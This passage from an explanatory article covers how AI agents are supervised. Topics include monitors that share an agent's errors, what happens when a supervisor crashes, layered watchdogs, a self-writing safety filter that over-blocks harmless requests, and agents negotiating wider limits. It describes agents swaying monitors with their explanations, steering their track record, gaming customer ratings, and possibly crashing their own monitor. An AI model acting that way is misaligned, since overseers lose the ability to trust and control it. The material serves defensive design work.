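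Other studies also find that models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more similar errors among models from the same developer, which suggests that choosing a supervisor from a different developer can help in some settings. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that errors become more alike as models become more capable. Even using a different kind of model as the judge may not prevent shared errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language-model judges repeated nearly all the confident errors of a model built for making decisions.

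These studies compare judges with one another, so they do not directly measure how often a monitor shares the mistakes of the agent it watches. Claude Code is a closer case because its monitor and agent come from the same family of models. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. The agent may have misread the user in the same way, but without a monitor from another family for comparison, nobody can tell whether shared training was the cause. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites another test in which automatic reviewers missed some overreach when requests were deliberately ambiguous.

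Anthropic's monitor reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or its tool results. When the researchers added these, the monitor became worse at detecting overreach. They suspect that the agent's explanations influenced the monitor's decisions. An operator who has to use the same model as both agent and monitor can at least withhold those explanations from the monitor.

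### When the supervisor stops

If the supervisor crashes, the agent can halt, continue unsupervised, or continue with reduced powers. The operator has to choose in advance, because the supervisor that would normally decide is no longer running.

The Self-Healing Harness lets the agent continue when supervision fails. If the scores arrive too late, the next turn goes ahead without them, and the harness only logs an error in the gate. But a rule on trial stays in force until the gate accepts or rejects it, so a long failure could leave an untested rule in place indefinitely. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that the agent pause instead if a human reviewer does not answer an approval request. According to Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation, a Claude Code session starts with manual approval if the automatic check is unavailable. It also switches to manual approval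 after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session, or ends the run if nobody is attending it.

One way to choose is to compare the expected harm with the value of the work. Let r be the number of harmful actions an hour that the supervisor would have stopped, H the average cost of each, and V the value of the agent's work per hour. Continuing is better than halting if:

r × H < V

The monitor in the first example stops about 0.4 harmful actions an hour. If each action would cost $50, the expected loss from an hour without the monitor is about $20, so an agent whose work is worth $100 an hour should continue. If each would cost $1,000, the expected loss is about $400 and the agent should halt.

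The true risk of continuing may be higher than this estimate, because the agent may have caused the supervisor's failure. For example, runaway subagents could fill a disk and crash the monitor, and harmful actions would then be unusually common while nothing was checking them. The average harm is also a poor guide when a single action could do irreversible damage.

| Default when the supervisor stops | When it is safer | Example |
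|---|---|---|
| Continue unsupervised | Mistakes are cheap and reversible, and stopping would do more harm | An agent that labels old log files |
| Halt | A mistake could be serious or permanent, and stopping is safe | An agent that issues refunds |
| Continue with reduced powers | Part of the work is low-risk, and another program can still enforce the limits | The outage agent |

If the outage agent's monitor or gate fails, the agent could keep reading logs and sending diagnoses, each with a warning that it is unchecked. Its harness would return to the last version that passed the gate, and the agent could not add rules, tools or subagents. The gateway and the program that starts the agent would enforce these limits, so both must work without the failed component. If the gateway fails, the agent loses access to the logs and the model and has to halt. The watchdog then sends new alerts to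 an engineer.

Some agents can cause damage if they halt immediately. An agent that stops halfway through moving a database could leave two incomplete copies. Such an agent should finish or reverse its current step before halting, following a procedure that engineers have tested.

### Who watches the watchdog?

Supervisors are often stacked in layers so that an outer one can check an inner one, but the outer one can also fail. The outer supervisor could check more than whether the inner one is running. Every hour, it could send the inner one a known mistake, such as a diagnosis that blames a deployment made after the fault began, and alert an engineer if the inner one accepts it.

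If every layer can block actions, the layers' false alarms also accumulate. In *A Self-Improving Architecture for Dynamic Safety in Large Language Models*, Slater (2025) tested a second safety filter behind Meta's classifier, Llama Guard 4. Llama Guard 4 missed 41 of 520 harmful requests, and the second filter caught all 41. But Llama Guard 4 also rejected 43% of harmless requests, and the second filter could not reverse those rejections.

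Two supervisors on separate machines protect against crashes better than one does. If each is down 1% of the time and they fail independently, the time without any supervisor falls from 88 hours a year to less than one. Duplicates do not help with mistakes they share, because two copies of the same monitor will accept the same bad diagnosis.

Disagreement between judges can reveal a fault even if nobody knows the right answers. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) uses this idea to test whether judges' grades are logically consistent with a required standard of accuracy. Suppose two judges grade the same 100 diagnoses, and one passes 90 while the other passes 40. They must disagree on at least 50 diagnoses, and at least one judge is wrong each time. They cannot both be 80% accurate, because they would then make at most 40 errors between them. However, the test can miss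 errors that the judges share.

A small fixed core does so little that people can check it thoroughly, which avoids the need for an endless series of supervisors. In Claude Code, rules that forbid an action or require a person's approval run before the model-based check, according to Anthropic's documentation, so a mistake by the model cannot cancel them. For the outage agent, the core could be the gateway's fixed rules and a short program that cuts the agent's powers when the monitor stops reporting. This core could not check whether a diagnosis is right, so the shop would still want layers to check the monitor's judgement and duplicates to keep the monitor available. If those failed, the agent's outer limits would remain in place.

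A person must ultimately be responsible for the core. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) distinguishes the power to withdraw an agent's authority from the power to shut it down. Different people can hold these powers, for example when a company runs an agent for a customer. With one switch at the gateway and another on the machine that runs the agent, the shop's engineers could stop its work even if one switch failed.

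### A supervisor that writes its own rules

Supervisors also need new rules when something happens that nobody foresaw. Slater's Self-Improving Safety Framework, published in November 2025, writes them automatically for a language model that answers individual requests. It follows the MAPE-K loop:

1. A filter compares each request with the stored policies and blocks it if it matches one.
2. If the request passes, the model writes an answer.
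3. A judge, GPT-4o, reads the request and the answer, and withholds the answer if it is harmful.
4. After each harmful answer, GPT-4 Turbo writes a policy to block similar requests.
5. The policy takes effect without a restart, so the filter can block the next such request by itself.

A policy is either a text pattern or an example request with a similarity threshold. One pattern in the experiments blocks text in which a word such as "hack" comes shortly before "passwords". It would also block a question about how to stop criminals who hack passwords.

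Slater ran the system five times on 520 harmful requests, starting each run with no policies. On average, a harmful answer reached the user for 0.27% of the requests. The system wrote about 240 policies per run, which blocked 4.38% of harmless requests. But most of the safety came from the judge, and Slater acknowledges that few harmful answers would have got through even without the learned policies. Slater also used the judge to measure the results, so they could miss some of its errors. In an earlier check, the judge caught all 200 harmful examples and wrongly flagged 8 of 200 harmless ones.

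A better test applied policies learned from 260 requests to 260 new ones. The policies alone blocked 68.5%, and the judge stopped all but one of the rest. The main benefit was speed, because the filter takes about 15 milliseconds and the judge takes about a second.

The system changes only its store of policies, while the judge, the model that writes policies and the order in which the filter applies them stay fixed. A learned policy can restrict the supervised model further, but it cannot permit a request that another policy blocks. However, the system checks only a new policy's format, not its effect on harmless requests, and it never removes old policies automatically. If each of the 240 policies contributed equally and independently to the false alarms, 2,400 such policies would block 36% of harmless requests.

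The supervised model cannot edit these policies, but its failures determine which ones the system writes. Slater warns that an attacker could provoke policies broad enough to block legitimate work. The outage agent could do the same by accident if a similar judge kept mistaking its log searches for attempts to steal data. The system would block more and more searches until an engineer switched off the policies responsible. The engineer might also switch off some useful policies, which could leave the rules looser even though the system itself can only tighten them.

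### An agent that asks for wider limits

An agent may sometimes have good reason to need more freedom, and *Architecting AgentOps Needs CHANGE* (Biswas, Bhatt and Vaidhyanathan, January 2026) proposes that it should be able to ask for it. CHANGE stands for six capabilities (contextualize, harmonize, anticipate, negotiate, generate and evolve), of which only negotiation concerns an agent's limits.

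In an example from Biswas and colleagues, a customer-service agent receives a complicated refund request that no rule covers. The agent explains its reasoning and asks for temporary permission to handle the case, and a supervisor approves, rejects or modifies the request for permission. If similar cases keep going well, the agent's limits widen to include them. Biswas and colleagues also allow a version in which the system adjusts the limits without a person. The paper presents a concept and reports no experiments.

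CHANGE openly lets the agent influence its limits through requests, but the agent can also influence them indirectly. Its explanation may persuade a supervisor who would have refused on the facts alone, as the tests of Anthropic's monitor suggest. It also chooses when to ask, so its record may consist mostly of easy cases. If customers' ratings define success, generous refunds will look like good decisions. The customer-service agent in an earlier experiment learned to give unsafe answers in this way.

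Repeated approval is not strong evidence of trust either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that it may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. People already loosen agents' limits for convenience. In June 2026, Anthropic found that almost half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing permission for commands, and many of these permissions let the agent run almost any command.

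A run of successes may also be too short to justify wider limits. If an agent handles 20 cases without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. It would need about 300 successes in a row to bring that figure down to 1%. Even then, the result applies only to similar cases, so a thousand correct diagnoses would not show that the outage agent can safely restart a payment service.

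The supervisor can reduce the agent's influence by choosing the evidence itself. It could draw cases at random from the protected record, judge them by outcomes the agent cannot affect, and grant permissions that expire. Automatic changes should only tighten the limits. Any loosening, including switching off a learned policy, should need independent approval.

The supervisor also needs testing after every change, because an improvement can introduce new mistakes. Anthropic revised its automatic check after Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, had tested it with artificial attacks. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic had not seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. The shop could run a new monitor alongside the old one for a week and have an engineer examine every case where their results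 differ. During that week, only the old monitor would be able to block actions.
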